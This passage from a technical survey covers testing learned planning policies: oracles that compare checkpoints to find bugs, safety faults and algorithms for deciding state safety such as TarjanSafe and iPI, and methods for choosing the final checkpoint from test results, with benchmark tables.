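| Childsnack | 60 | 42 | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| Ferry | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Floortile | 60 | 22 | 24 | 33 | 33 |
| Miconic | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Rovers | 39 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Satellite | 60 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Sokoban | 43 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
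| Spanner | 84 | 81 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Transport | 55 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 |

With ten policies, coverage rose from 42 to 53 tasks in Childsnack and from 22 to 33 in Floortile. Over all domains, it rose from 448 to 489 of 594 tasks, and five policies solved 485. So a policy that ranks lower on average may solve tasks that the selected one can't. Plan costs improved less, with the largest drop in Satellite, where the average plan cost on the tasks that every portfolio solved fell from 58.6 to 54.2.

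Running ten slow networks in turn would lose much of the speed that makes policies attractive. But a tester has more time than a controller and can use the extra runs to look for bugs.

### Choosing which checkpoints to run

Sievers and colleagues gave the oracle 20 checkpoints besides the tested policy, but running all of them from every state would take too long. The basic oracle therefore runs at most five per state and chooses them by their past success. For each checkpoint $\pi_i$, it computes

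$$R(\pi_i) = \frac{\text{bugs found by } \pi_i}{\text{runs of } \pi_i}$$

and tries the checkpoint with the highest ratio first. If this one doesn't find a cheaper plan, the oracle moves on to the next. It stops a checkpoint's run as soon as its cost reaches that of the tested policy, because the run can no longer prove anything. Every ratio starts at 1, which gives untried checkpoints priority.

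The rule keeps checkpoints that specialise in certain kinds of state, provided they find some bugs early on. But it can also drop a checkpoint too soon, because one run without a bug reduces a new checkpoint's ratio from 1 to 0. Once five other checkpoints have each found a bug, their ratios will always be above 0, and the rule will never choose the checkpoint with a ratio of 0 again. Occasionally choosing a checkpoint at random would prevent this.

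### Combining parts of different runs

The extended oracle also compares policies at intermediate states. Suppose the tested policy's run has a cost of 10, of which 4 comes before an intermediate state and 6 after it. A checkpoint might fail from the original state but reach the goal from the intermediate state at a cost of 3. The first part of the tested policy's run and the checkpoint's run then form a plan of cost 7, so the original state is a bug.

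The oracle doesn't have to assemble this plan. Let $s_{j-1}$ and $s_j$ be consecutive states on the tested policy's run, and let *c* be the cost of the step between them. If $s_j$ is a bug and the run reaches the goal, then

$$V^*(s_{j-1}) \le V^*(s_j) + c < V^\pi(s_j) + c = V^\pi(s_{j-1}).$$

The earlier state is therefore also a bug, and the same argument applies to every state before it. If the run never reaches the goal but includes a solvable state, all the states before that one are qualitative bugs. The oracle goes through the run backwards and, at each state, has a 30 per cent chance of calling the checkpoints. Once it finds a bug, it flags all the earlier states without further comparisons.

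Flagging a whole stretch of a run doesn't identify which decision in it caused the problem. *Is This a Good Decision?* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) uses heuristic search to address the narrower question of whether a given action is optimal in a given state.

Finally, the extended oracle stores upper bounds, as the 2023 oracles do, but it records the steps of all the policies it runs. Even a checkpoint that never reaches the goal can provide a useful step. For example, a checkpoint that steps down from cell 2 of the ring and up from cell 1 moves between them forever, so comparing its cost with the tested policy's cannot show a bug. But its run contains the step from cell 2 to cell 1. If cell 1 already has the bound 1, this step gives cell 2 the bound 2, which proves that cell 2 is a bug in the policy that always steps up.

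A combination of policies can be better than any of the individual policies. The appendix of *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) gives a small example with one policy that always goes left and another that always goes right. Each earns a reward of 1/2. Switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns the maximum of 1.

### Results of the 2026 comparison

Sievers and colleagues compared their oracles with the combined oracle from 2023, the best until then. They also built a joint oracle that tries the 2023 oracle first and runs the extended policy comparison only if the 2023 oracle doesn't flag the state. The two parts share their bounds. Each task had up to 100 pool states and a limit of two hours. The table shows what share of the states each oracle flagged, counting only states that all oracles processed. The policy solved every tested state in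 Ferry and Miconic.

| Domain | Unsolved: 2023 oracle | Unsolved: policy comparison | Unsolved: joint oracle | Solved: 2023 oracle | Solved: policy comparison | Solved: joint oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 48.1 | 35.4 | 75.0 | 33.4 | 68.5 | 77.4 |
| Childsnack | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 42.4 | 25.7 | 42.8 |
| Ferry | – | – | – | 7.0 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Floortile | 2.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 31.6 | 23.3 | 32.4 |
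| Miconic | – | – | – | 51.9 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| Rovers | 99.4 | 44.1 | 99.2 | 37.5 | 29.3 | 37.7 |
| Satellite | 96.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 47.0 | 36.1 | 50.9 |
| Sokoban | 73.2 | 6.1 | 73.2 | 28.5 | 5.3 | 28.5 |
| Spanner | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 79.4 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Transport | 98.6 | 95.7 | 99.3 | 36.9 | 47.1 | 56.3 |

The gain was largest in Blocksworld, where the joint oracle flagged 77.4 per cent of the solved states, compared with 33.4 per cent for the 2023 oracle. The joint oracle also helped considerably in Transport and Ferry. It did slightly worse than the 2023 oracle only on unsolved states in Rovers.

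In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, policy comparison added nothing. By itself, it flagged only 6.1 per cent of the unsolved states, whereas the 2023 oracle flagged 73.2 per cent. Policy comparison probably did poorly because the checkpoints fail on the same tasks. The selected policy solved only 7 of the 43 tasks, and adding nine more raised the total to 8. Hill climbing, which doesn't depend on the training, proved 60.1 per cent of the unsolved states to be bugs.

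The reverse happened on unsolved states in Floortile. Hill climbing flagged none of them, the 2023 oracle flagged 2.6 per cent, and the checkpoints flagged 9.3 per cent. This fits the coverage results, where ten policies together solved one and a half times as many tasks as the selected policy. A tester who has both checkpoints and a planner should therefore use both.

Most of the benefit of policy comparison came from its basic form, which compares only complete runs from the test state. In Blocksworld, the basic form exposed 65.3 per cent of the solved states as bugs, and the extended oracle exposed 68.5 per cent. The extension helped more with unsolved states in Transport, raising the share from 85.5 to 95.7 per cent.

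The value of dominance functions also varied by domain. In Miconic, comparing states by dominance without any search flagged 46.8 per cent of the solved states, three times as many as Aras. But in Childsnack, Floortile, Rovers, Sokoban and Spanner, the full 2023 oracle flagged at most 0.1 percentage points more of the solved states than Aras alone.

Sievers and colleagues attribute the joint oracle's success partly to the shared bounds. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. In every domain, the joint oracle's flagged share is below the sum of the shares of its two components, so its success may only reflect the components finding different bugs. Measuring the effect of sharing would require running both components without shared bounds and counting the states that at least one of them flags.

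In 2022, Steinmetz and colleagues found no bugs in Spanner and noted that every plan in the domain was optimal. The 2026 experiments did find quantitative bugs there, but they used tasks from a planning competition held in 2023. Those tasks must allow plans of different costs, since otherwise no state could be a quantitative bug.

A low share of states flagged as bugs is harder to interpret among the unsolved states. In Childsnack, the joint oracle flagged 3.2 per cent of 2,493 such states. The others may be unsolvable, or they may be bugs that none of the oracles could prove. Missed bugs could distort a ranking of policies by bug count.

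## Safety bugs and the decisions that cause them

In 2025, Jain and colleagues applied the framework to safety. In their tasks, a run can begin in any of several initial states, and an action can have several outcomes, which the model lists without probabilities. The testing objective is to avoid unsafe conditions, such as a crash, throughout the run. Reaching the goal matters only because it ends the run.

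### When an unsafe run reveals a bug

A policy is safe from a state if none of its possible runs from there meets the unsafe condition. A state is safe if at least one policy is safe from it. A bug is a safe state from which the tested policy is not safe.

If the policy accelerates towards a wall, the state is a bug, and so is every earlier state from which another policy could still have avoided the wall. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that turned a corner 27 steps before the crash. The state at the corner is also a bug, even if the policy took the corner perfectly. A crash is not a bug if another car can hit ours whatever ours does.

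For example, in a simplified version of one of their benchmarks, a truck drives along a line and must not go past position 10. In each step, it brakes by one unit of speed, keeps its speed or accelerates by one unit, and then moves forward by its new speed. The tested policy always accelerates.

| Position | Speed | Can another policy still stay on the line? | Bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
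| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 4 | No | No |
| 15 | 5 | No, the truck has left the line | No |

A truck that brakes three times from position 6 moves to 8, then to 9, and stops there. From position 10 at speed 4, even braking takes it to 13, so that state is unsafe and not a bug, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Faults

The four bugs in the table all come from one mistake. Steinmetz and colleagues had left open how to find such mistakes, and Jain and colleagues solved this for safety by defining faults. A policy commits a fault when it is in a safe state and chooses an action that has an unsafe state among its possible outcomes. In the example, the only fault is the acceleration at position 6. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues describe a policy that stops at a red light 17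 times before it drives too fast. To repair this policy, a developer needs to know which decision to change.

To find faults, a program works backwards along an unsafe run and determines whether each state is safe. In the example, it first finds that the state at position 10 is unsafe. It then finds a way to stop from position 6, which proves that the acceleration there is a fault. The program stores every answer, so later searches can stop at any state it has already checked.

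If every action has only one outcome, an unsafe run from a safe state contains exactly one fault, because no policy can get back from an unsafe state to a safe one. If actions can have several outcomes, the run can contain more than one fault. For example, a truck may take a bend so fast that it could skid off the road, but happen not to skid. That decision was a fault, but the truck is still in a safe state, where the policy can make another faulty decision. The program therefore has to continue back to the start of the run and also check outcomes that did not occur.

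Cascioli and colleagues point out that a policy without faults is safe if all initial states are safe. Every unsafe run would have to pass from a safe state to an unsafe one, and the decision that allowed this would be a fault. However, a run that begins in an unsafe state can end in a crash without any fault.

### The limits of a worst-case definition

Because the model has no probabilities, a very unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one. Suppose the truck's brakes can fail in any step. In the worst case they fail every time, so a moving truck is safe only if it is certain to reach the goal first, and setting off at all may be a fault. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who could be hit by a meteorite while crossing the road, where it makes little sense to "fix" the decision to cross. They suggest instead defining a fault as a decision after which no policy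 can keep the probability of failure below a chosen limit, but they leave the search for such faults to future work.

Under this definition, a bad decision can also fail to count as a fault. If an accident is possible from every state whatever the policy does, no state is safe, so there are no bugs or faults however recklessly the policy drives. One of the benchmarks comes close to this. On its icy one-way line, the truck can stay safe only by reaching the goal, but it may slide past the packages it has to collect, so no policy is safe from the initial states. To get useful results, a tester has to leave such accidents out of the model or accept that the test will miss mistakes made in states where no policy can rule them out.

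### Steering the outcomes towards a crash

The fuzzer looks for runs of the tested policy that end in the unsafe condition. It picks a random initial state and lets the policy choose every action. When an action has several possible outcomes, the fuzzer continues from the one that seems closest to the unsafe condition. Every state it collects therefore lies on a run the policy could produce by itself, which is not true of the random walks in classical planning.

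The fuzzer estimates how close a state is to being unsafe from the numbers in the unsafe condition. If the condition is "position at least 11", a truck at position 6 has a distance of 5. The fuzzer adds up the distances if several requirements must all hold, and takes the smallest if any one of them is enough.

This estimate is crude. Two outcomes that leave the truck in the same position at different speeds have the same distance, although the faster truck is in more danger. When outcomes tie, the fuzzer looks two steps ahead, then three, and so on. At each depth it checks every possible outcome of the policy's actions. It stops when one state is closer than all the others at that depth, when it finds an unsafe run, or when there are no states left to examine.

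Jain and colleagues compared five versions of the fuzzer on 13 benchmarks, with 1,000 attempts per version on each task. The baseline picked outcomes at random. Two versions looked only one step ahead, and two looked as far ahead as necessary. In each pair, one version always moved to the closest state, while the other drew a state at random, with a state one unit closer about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.

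The fuzzer found clearly more unsafe runs with the distance estimates in most of the benchmarks where actions can have several outcomes. The versions with unlimited lookahead found the most but also took by far the longest. No version found an unsafe run in Blocksworld. All versions behaved identically in the four control problems, such as Cart-Pole, because actions there have only one outcome and the fuzzer has nothing to choose after the initial state.

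### How far a safe policy is from the tested one

Changing one of the policy's decisions fixes some bugs, while others require entirely different behaviour. Jain and colleagues measure this difference with a radius *r*. A state is *r*-safe if some safe policy departs from the tested policy at most *r* times on any run from that state. An *r*-safe state is an *r*-bug if the tested policy is unsafe from it.

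Suppose a stopped truck can park, which ends the run. Starting from position 6, four decisions of the policy that always accelerates would then have to change, three to braking and the last to parking. From position 0, where the truck is standing still, it could park at once, so that state is a 1-bug. Position 6 is also a 1-bug for a policy that accelerates there but brakes and parks correctly everywhere else.

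A developer can thus conclude from a 1-bug that the policy already acts safely apart from one decision on each run. When actions have several possible outcomes, fixing a 1-bug can require more than one change to the policy. If an action can lead to two different states and the policy errs in both, each run contains only one error, but a repair has to change the policy in both states. Jain and colleagues' description of a 1-bug as a bug that a single changed decision would fix is therefore not quite right in such cases.

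Repeated decisions cause the opposite problem. Without the parking action, a truck that has stopped at the end of the line must stay still forever. If the tested policy would accelerate there, the safe policy differs from it at every step, so the state is not an *r*-bug for any finite *r*, even though the developer would need to correct the policy's decision in only one state. Jain and colleagues also considered counting changes over the whole policy rather than along each run, but early experiments showed that this took too much computation.

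### Deciding whether a state is safe

The oracle and the fault analysis both depend on a search that decides whether a state is safe. Jain and colleagues designed one for this purpose, called TarjanSafe. With no limit on departures, it works as follows:

1. If the state meets the unsafe condition or the search has already proved it unsafe, answer "unsafe". If it is a goal or the search has already proved it safe, answer "safe".
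2. Otherwise, choose an action and examine each of its possible outcomes in the same way.
3. If any outcome is unsafe, reject the action and try the next one. If no action is left, record the state as unsafe.
4. If an outcome leads back to a state that the search is still examining, accept it for the moment.

The last rule makes the search fast. A policy that repeats a loop of states forever without meeting the unsafe condition is safe, so the search can stop as soon as it finds such a loop. For example, a stopped truck is safe because it can keep its speed at zero.

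An answer that relies on a loop is provisional because the search may still find a problem elsewhere in the loop. TarjanSafe therefore uses Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm to identify groups of states that can all reach one another. It finishes checking a group before it records the group's entry state as safe. For a finite radius, the search also tracks how many departures remain.

The researchers compared TarjanSafe with three established algorithms for Markov decision processes, which they adapted to the same question. These compute a worst-case cost *J* for each state:

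$$J(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \max_{s'} J(s') \,\Big]$$

Here *s*′ ranges over the possible outcomes of action *a* in state *s*. For a finite radius *r*, $C(s,a)$ is 1 if *a* differs from the tested policy's action and 0 otherwise. The cost is 0 at a goal and $r+1$ once the unsafe condition holds. A state is *r*-safe if its lowest possible cost is at most *r*. At position 6, the policy that always accelerates would need four changes to avoid a crash. With *r* = 4, those changes have a total cost of 4 and a crash has a cost of 5, so the state is 4-safe. With *r* = 1, a crash has a cost of 2, so the lowest possible cost is 2 and the state is not 1-safe. If the number of changes is unlimited, each change has a cost of 0, a crash has a cost of 1, and a state is safe if its lowest possible cost is 0.

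The algorithms have to start with a cost of 0 for every state. A loop without departures adds no cost, so the equation alone doesn't determine whether the states on it have a cost of 0 or more. When the algorithms start at 0, the costs rise only where a crash or a departure requires it.

Value iteration lists all the states and updates their costs until the costs stop changing. LAO* and LRTDP concentrate on states that a promising policy would visit, but they also update costs repeatedly. TarjanSafe instead searches for one complete safe policy and stops when it finds one.

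### Run times

The tested policies were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. For the new benchmarks, the researchers chose the best-performing unsafe policy. They ran each algorithm on up to 1,000 states per task from the fuzzer's unsafe runs, with limits of 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory per state.

Value iteration almost always ran out of memory. The other algorithms decided almost all states within a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe without a limit on departures was the fastest overall, both for bugs and for unsafe states. LRTDP was slightly slower but did slightly better on the hardest unsafe states.

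Limiting the search to one or two departures did not make bugs easier to confirm, and the limited search missed many of them. The unlimited search usually finds a safe policy quickly by using a loop that includes a departure, which is not possible with a finite radius.

In the fault analysis, unlimited TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs, and in almost all of those it found exactly one. The other 14 per cent may include runs that began in an unsafe state and runs where the search ran out of time or memory.

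Cascioli and colleagues later applied the same fuzzing and fault analysis to decision-tree policies trained to imitate the neural networks. They alternated between finding faults and repairing the policy. The table gives the share of test start states from which the original policy was unsafe, and the total number of faults and total analysis time over all rounds. The two line benchmarks are the larger versions without ice.

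| Benchmark | Unsafe start states, % | Faults found | Time for fault analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (one variant) | 1.1 | 1 | 6 minutes |
| Transport | 2.3 | 26 | 11 minutes |
| Beluga (4 jigs) | 100.0 | 203 | 10 minutes |
| One-way line | 100.0 | 11,349 | 1 hour |
| Two-way line | 80.9 | 14,185 | 1 minute |
| Inverted Pendulum | 2.9 | 357 | 54 minutes |
| Follow Car | 22.4 | 2,224 | 2 minutes |

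The analysis time depends much more on the benchmark than on the number of faults. On a large icy line, the analysis ran out of memory before it found any faults.

Formal verification, which tries to prove that a policy has no unsafe runs, took much longer and often reached its 12-hour limit. Without it, the repaired policy was less safe in only one benchmark, so the fuzzer found most of the unsafe behaviour by itself.

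### Why safety is often cheap to test

The oracles for plan cost took hours per task and left many states undecided. Part of the difference from safety oracles is that a cost oracle has to find a better way to the goal than a policy trained for that purpose. A safety oracle can ignore the goal and only needs to find a safe loop.

The tested network also adds less to the run time. Lookahead oracles have to run slow ASNets many times for each state, whereas TarjanSafe without a radius never calls the policy, because whether a state is safe depends only on the task. However, the tasks and networks differ between these studies, so their run times don't show how much each cause contributes.

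TarjanSafe can also be very slow. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) constructs tasks in which every state lies on a loop through the first state. The search can't record any state as safe until it has finished, so it re-examines a state each time it reaches it by a different route. With 30 layers, such a task has 62 states but more than a billion routes.

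They proposed a replacement called iPI, which starts with one preferred action per state and changes it only if it can lead to a state already proved unsafe. It examines each state at most once per round, and every unsuccessful round proves at least one more state unsafe, so there can't be more rounds than states. On larger versions of the 2025 benchmarks, iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe and decided almost all states within a second. It was far faster than TarjanSafe on safe states in Flappy Bird, where a bird has to avoid obstacles on an endlessly repeating track.

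Schmalz and Jain also tried working backwards from all the states that meet the unsafe condition. This has the best worst-case run time in theory, but the program ran out of memory while listing those states because there were so many. The benchmarks were easy for the other two algorithms because a safe loop or a proof of unsafety was usually close to the state being checked, not because the tasks were small.

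Proving a fault is harder than proving a bug. To prove a bug, the search needs to find one safe policy, and to prove a fault it must also show that no policy is safe starting from one of the decision's possible outcomes. TarjanSafe was still competitive at proving faults, but LRTDP did better on the most difficult tasks.

Jain and colleagues recommend 1-constrained faults as a reliable substitute because a limit on departures leaves fewer alternatives to rule out. A 1-constrained fault is a decision that leads from a 1-safe state to one that is not 1-safe, and it can differ from the true fault. In the example with the parking action, the truck is 1-safe at position 0 but not at position 1, so the 1-constrained fault is the first acceleration. The true fault is at position 6, where the truck could still have stopped in time.

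## Choosing the final policy from test results

Policy testing can also help a developer decide which checkpoint to keep. In 2025, Eisenhut and colleagues tested all the checkpoints on the same states and kept the one with the best combined result.

### Why the last checkpoint can be a poor choice

Many developers keep the last checkpoint or the one with the lowest training loss. In imitation learning, the loss measures how far the policy's choices are from the teacher's on the training states. It scores each decision separately, so a policy with fewer wrong decisions can still produce worse runs.

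On the ring, the policy that always steps up is wrong in cells 1 and 2, but it reaches cell 0 from every cell. A later checkpoint might learn to step down from cell 2 but still step up from cell 1. Its loss would probably be lower, because it makes only one wrong choice. But this is the looping policy from the earlier example, which moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 and never reaches cell 0 from either.

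Even on held-out data, a policy's loss can be a poor guide to its success rate. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) ranked 12 checkpoints from each training run of simulated robots by their loss on ten successful runs that were kept out of training. They then compared this ranking with the checkpoints' actual success rates using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. The correlation averaged 0.52 when the held-out runs were demonstrations and −0.10 when they came from earlier policies. One reason Kim and colleagues give is that a policy can recover from some errors but not from others. Another is that after a serious error, the policy no longer visits the recorded states, so predicting well in those states does little to help it succeed.

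In reinforcement learning, a policy can also get worse during training and later recover. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) found that common ways of choosing a policy can select one much worse than the best. It recommends separate validation runs, with a limit on the computation they use. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) gives an example from a humanoid robot that balances on one leg. The training reward levelled off while the validation success rate still varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints, and the best checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward.

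The choice of checkpoint can change which training method looks better. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) compared robot policies trained with and without an additional encoder network. On one task, the encoder raised the success rate by 4.4 points at the final checkpoints. With checkpoints selected from the same training runs by validation loss, the encoder lowered the success rate by 4.1 points.

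### The same states for every candidate

A comparison of checkpoints is fair only if all of them face the same test states. The biased fuzzers described earlier prevent a fair comparison because they steer towards states where the tested policy has long or roundabout runs. With the ring policy that always steps up, such a fuzzer tends to collect cells 1 and 2. If a developer used this pool to test the opposite policy, which always steps down, the oracle would find no bugs, because stepping down is optimal in both cells. But the two policies are equally good, and the second has its bugs in cells 4 and 5.

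Giving each candidate its own biased pool wouldn't help either, since the bias may expose one candidate's bugs better than another's. Eisenhut and colleagues therefore used the unbiased pools described earlier, which don't depend on any policy.

They also used the same quick bound-maintenance oracle for all candidates, with a limit of two minutes per task. The test may still be stricter for some candidates than for others, because the oracle takes some of its upper bounds from the tested policy's own runs.

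### A score with three parts

The test score has three parts with equal weight:

- the number of validation tasks that the candidate solves from the initial state
- the share of tested pool states that it solves
- the share of tested pool states that the oracle flags as bugs, where lower is better

Each part of a candidate's score is relative to the best candidate in that category. If one candidate solves a single validation task and the others solve none, it gets the full mark for this part. If another candidate solves every task, a candidate that solves only one scores barely higher on this part than one that solves none.

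If a candidate policy fails from a task's initial state, Eisenhut and colleagues skip that task's pool and count every state in it as both unsolved and a bug. This may be too harsh, because the policy might solve some of the states and others may be unsolvable. But it saves time on tasks that are too large for the policy, and it stops a policy from getting a low bug rate by solving only the easiest tasks.

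Eisenhut and colleagues describe the scaling in words. One formula that fits their description is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{T}{T_{\text{best}}} + \frac{S}{S_{\text{best}}} + \frac{U}{U_{\text{best}}}\right),$$

where *T* is the number of tasks solved, *S* is the share of pool states solved and *U* is the share of pool states not flagged as bugs. Suppose there are ten validation tasks with ten pool states each, and three candidates:

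| Candidate | Tasks solved | Pool states solved | Pool states not flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 | 50 | 0.89 |
| B | 9 | 85 | 70 | 0.97 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 48 | 0.59 |

Candidate B fails on one task, so the oracle tests it on 90 states and flags 20 of them. The ten states of the failed task also count as bugs, which leaves 70 states that don't. The oracle tests candidate C on 50 states and flags two, but the 50 untested states also count as bugs, which leaves 48.

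A developer who counted only solved tasks would choose A, and one who compared only bug rates among the tested states would choose C, which has the lowest at 4 per cent. B has the best score. It solves one task fewer than A but has far fewer bugs.

The number of solved tasks counts for more than its one-third weight, because each failed task lowers all three parts. Eisenhut and colleagues report that the pool results mostly break ties between candidates that solve about the same number of tasks, and Sievers and colleagues also describe them as tie-breakers.

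In preliminary trials, giving more weight to the pool results worked less well, and so did selecting on bugs alone. One likely reason is that oracles flag few unsolved states in some domains, such as Childsnack. Selecting on bugs alone can therefore favour a policy that fails over one that reaches the goal by a needlessly long route, because a long route is easier to prove sub-optimal than a failure.

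### Coverage of the selected policies

Eisenhut and colleagues tested the method on ASNets in ten domains from a 2023 planning competition. In each domain, they trained on 20 small tasks and kept about 40 others for validation. Some of the validation tasks were too large for the teacher to solve in a reasonable time, so they could not validate by loss, which requires the teacher's plans. They started from four random sets of weights and trained each for 60 epochs, or rounds of training, which produced 240 candidates. They ran the whole experiment four times.

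The experiments compared five ways to choose the final policy from the same candidates. The first applies the original ASNet stopping rule, or takes the last policy if training never meets it. The second takes the policy with the lowest training loss. The third takes the one that solves the most validation tasks, and the fourth uses the test score. The fifth takes the policy that solves the most test tasks, which is impossible in practice but gives an approximate upper limit. The table shows the average number of test tasks solved.

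| Domain | Test tasks | Original rule | Training loss | Validation tasks solved | Test score | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 60 | 39.3 | 42.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| Childsnack | 60 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 43.3 |
| Ferry | 63 | 38.5 | 55.3 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Floortile | 60 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.5 | 23.0 | 25.8 |
| Miconic | 70 | 48.8 | 56.3 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
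| Rovers | 39 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 15.0 |
| Satellite | 60 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 56.3 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| Sokoban | 43 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Spanner | 84 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 81.8 | 73.0 | 82.3 |
| Transport | 55 | 37.0 | 34.0 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |

Both validation methods beat both training-based methods in every domain. The difference was largest in Spanner, where the policies chosen by the training-based methods solved 6 of 84 tasks, although other candidates solved about 80.

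Most of this gain came from using validation tasks at all. Over all domains, the policies chosen by the original rule solved 268 of 594 test tasks. Choosing by the number of solved validation tasks raised this to 432, and choosing by the test score raised it to 434. The test score did better than the count in four domains, equally well in five, and worse in Spanner.

The averages don't show how reliable these differences are. In Spanner, the policies chosen by test score solved 35 fewer tasks in total over the four repetitions, so a single poor choice could account for the whole difference. A single choice could also account for the 16 more tasks they solved in Miconic.

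### Bug rates of the selected policies

The advantage of the test score is clearer in the bug rates. Eisenhut and colleagues tested the selected policies on new pools from the test tasks, with a stronger oracle that included Aras and could run for up to 12 hours per task. They used only tasks that all the compared policies solved from the initial state.

| Domain | Pool states solved, %: validation count | Pool states solved, %: test score | Flagged as bugs, %: validation count | Flagged as bugs, %: test score |
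|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 96.6 | 96.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Childsnack | 26.9 | 26.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Ferry | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Floortile | 20.1 | 20.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Miconic | 99.3 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 47.5 |
| Rovers | 81.9 | 81.9 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Satellite | 95.5 | 97.4 | 39.4 | 34.4 |
| Sokoban | 83.4 | 83.8 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| Spanner | 89.5 | 85.3 | 49.5 | 43.8 |
| Transport | 94.1 | 98.2 | 30.3 | 21.4 |

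In Miconic, Satellite and Transport, the policies chosen by the test score solved more states and had clearly fewer bugs. In Miconic and Transport, they also had lower bug rates than the policies chosen in hindsight for their coverage. Since the policies solved nearly all the states in these domains, most of the difference must come from better plans. Choosing by test score therefore helps developers who care about plan cost in a way that the number of solved tasks doesn't measure.

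The lower bug rate in Spanner is less convincing. It fell by 5.7 points, but the share of solved states fell too, by 4.2 points. Oracles can rarely prove that a failure in Spanner is a bug, so much of the apparent improvement may come from states that the policy no longer solves.

In Childsnack and Rovers, the two methods have the same figures, including coverage, so they probably selected the same policies. The test score can't improve the choice if one candidate is better in every respect.

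Testing 240 candidates on 40 tasks for up to two minutes each can take 320 hours of computing time per repetition. The candidates can run in parallel, and skipping failed tasks reduces the total. Eisenhut and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether more training tasks would have been a better use of the time, but they point out that the teacher couldn't have solved the largest validation tasks, which limits this alternative.

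### Validation on tasks of growing size

A fixed set of validation tasks can't distinguish between candidates that solve all of them. The test score addresses this by adding more states for each task. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the tasks larger until the candidate starts to fail.

Their method, dynamic coverage validation, measures the size of a task by its number of objects. It works as follows:

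1. Start one object above the largest training task.
2. Generate ten random tasks of this size and run the candidate on each, with a limit on the number of steps.
3. Record the share of tasks solved.
4. Add one object and repeat until the share drops below 30 per cent.
5. Add up the recorded shares to get the candidate's score.

For example, a candidate that solves 100, 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the tasks at successive sizes scores 2.5. Another that solves 90, 90, 70, 40 and 10 per cent scores 3.0 and is selected, although it does worse at the smallest size.

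The researchers tested the method on graph neural network policies in nine domains. For comparison, they selected policies from the same training runs by loss and by coverage on a fixed set with only four tasks of each size. For six of the domains, the table shows the largest task size the selected policies reached before coverage dropped below a threshold for several sizes in a row.

| Domain | Loss on fixed tasks | Coverage on fixed tasks | Growing tasks |
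|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Gripper | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Rovers | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Transport | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| VisitAll | 64 | 196 | 484 |

Selecting policies on growing tasks gave the best result in all nine domains. Selecting by coverage on fixed tasks gave worse results than selecting by loss in several domains, probably because of ties. The selection program replaces its current choice only if a later candidate does better, so once a candidate solves every fixed task, no later candidate can replace it.

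An earlier version of the paper, *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies for Classical Planning*, reports a similar but less consistent advantage for growing tasks. In Ferry, selecting by loss gave a policy that scaled to size 75, while selecting by growing tasks gave one that scaled to size 74. In VisitAll, growing tasks still did best, but the selected policy reached only size 225.

Testing policies on growing tasks took about eight times as long as measuring coverage on fixed tasks, and the method requires a program that generates solvable tasks of any size. A large task can also be easy, as in the earlier version's example of a transport task with 500 trucks and only one package.

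Chance also affects the scores, because the published algorithm generates new tasks for every candidate. If a candidate can solve half of all tasks of a given size, its measured success rate on ten of them has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Giving every candidate the same tasks would make the comparison fairer, as common pools do for the test score.

The two methods also measure different things. Growing tasks show how far a policy scales from ordinary initial states, but all plans within the step limit count equally, regardless of length. The researchers still found that the selected policies' plans were as short as the others' or shorter in every domain except Satellite. A developer could use growing tasks to find the candidates that scale furthest, and then use pool states to choose among them.

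### Test suites that several policies choose

In reinforcement learning, testers usually generate states to make one particular policy fail. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, a method for selecting states that are difficult for policies in general, so that developers can reuse them to test later policies.

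It takes candidate states from any fuzzer and runs a set of *m* policies from each. Each test case also fixes the random events. The difficulty of a test case *x* is

$$d(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail}}{m} & \text{if at least one policy passes,} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If 14 of 15 policies fail a test case, its difficulty is 0.93. If all 15 fail, its difficulty is 0, because the task may be impossible. As in the checks with a rival policy, one success proves that the failures were avoidable, at least under the same random events.

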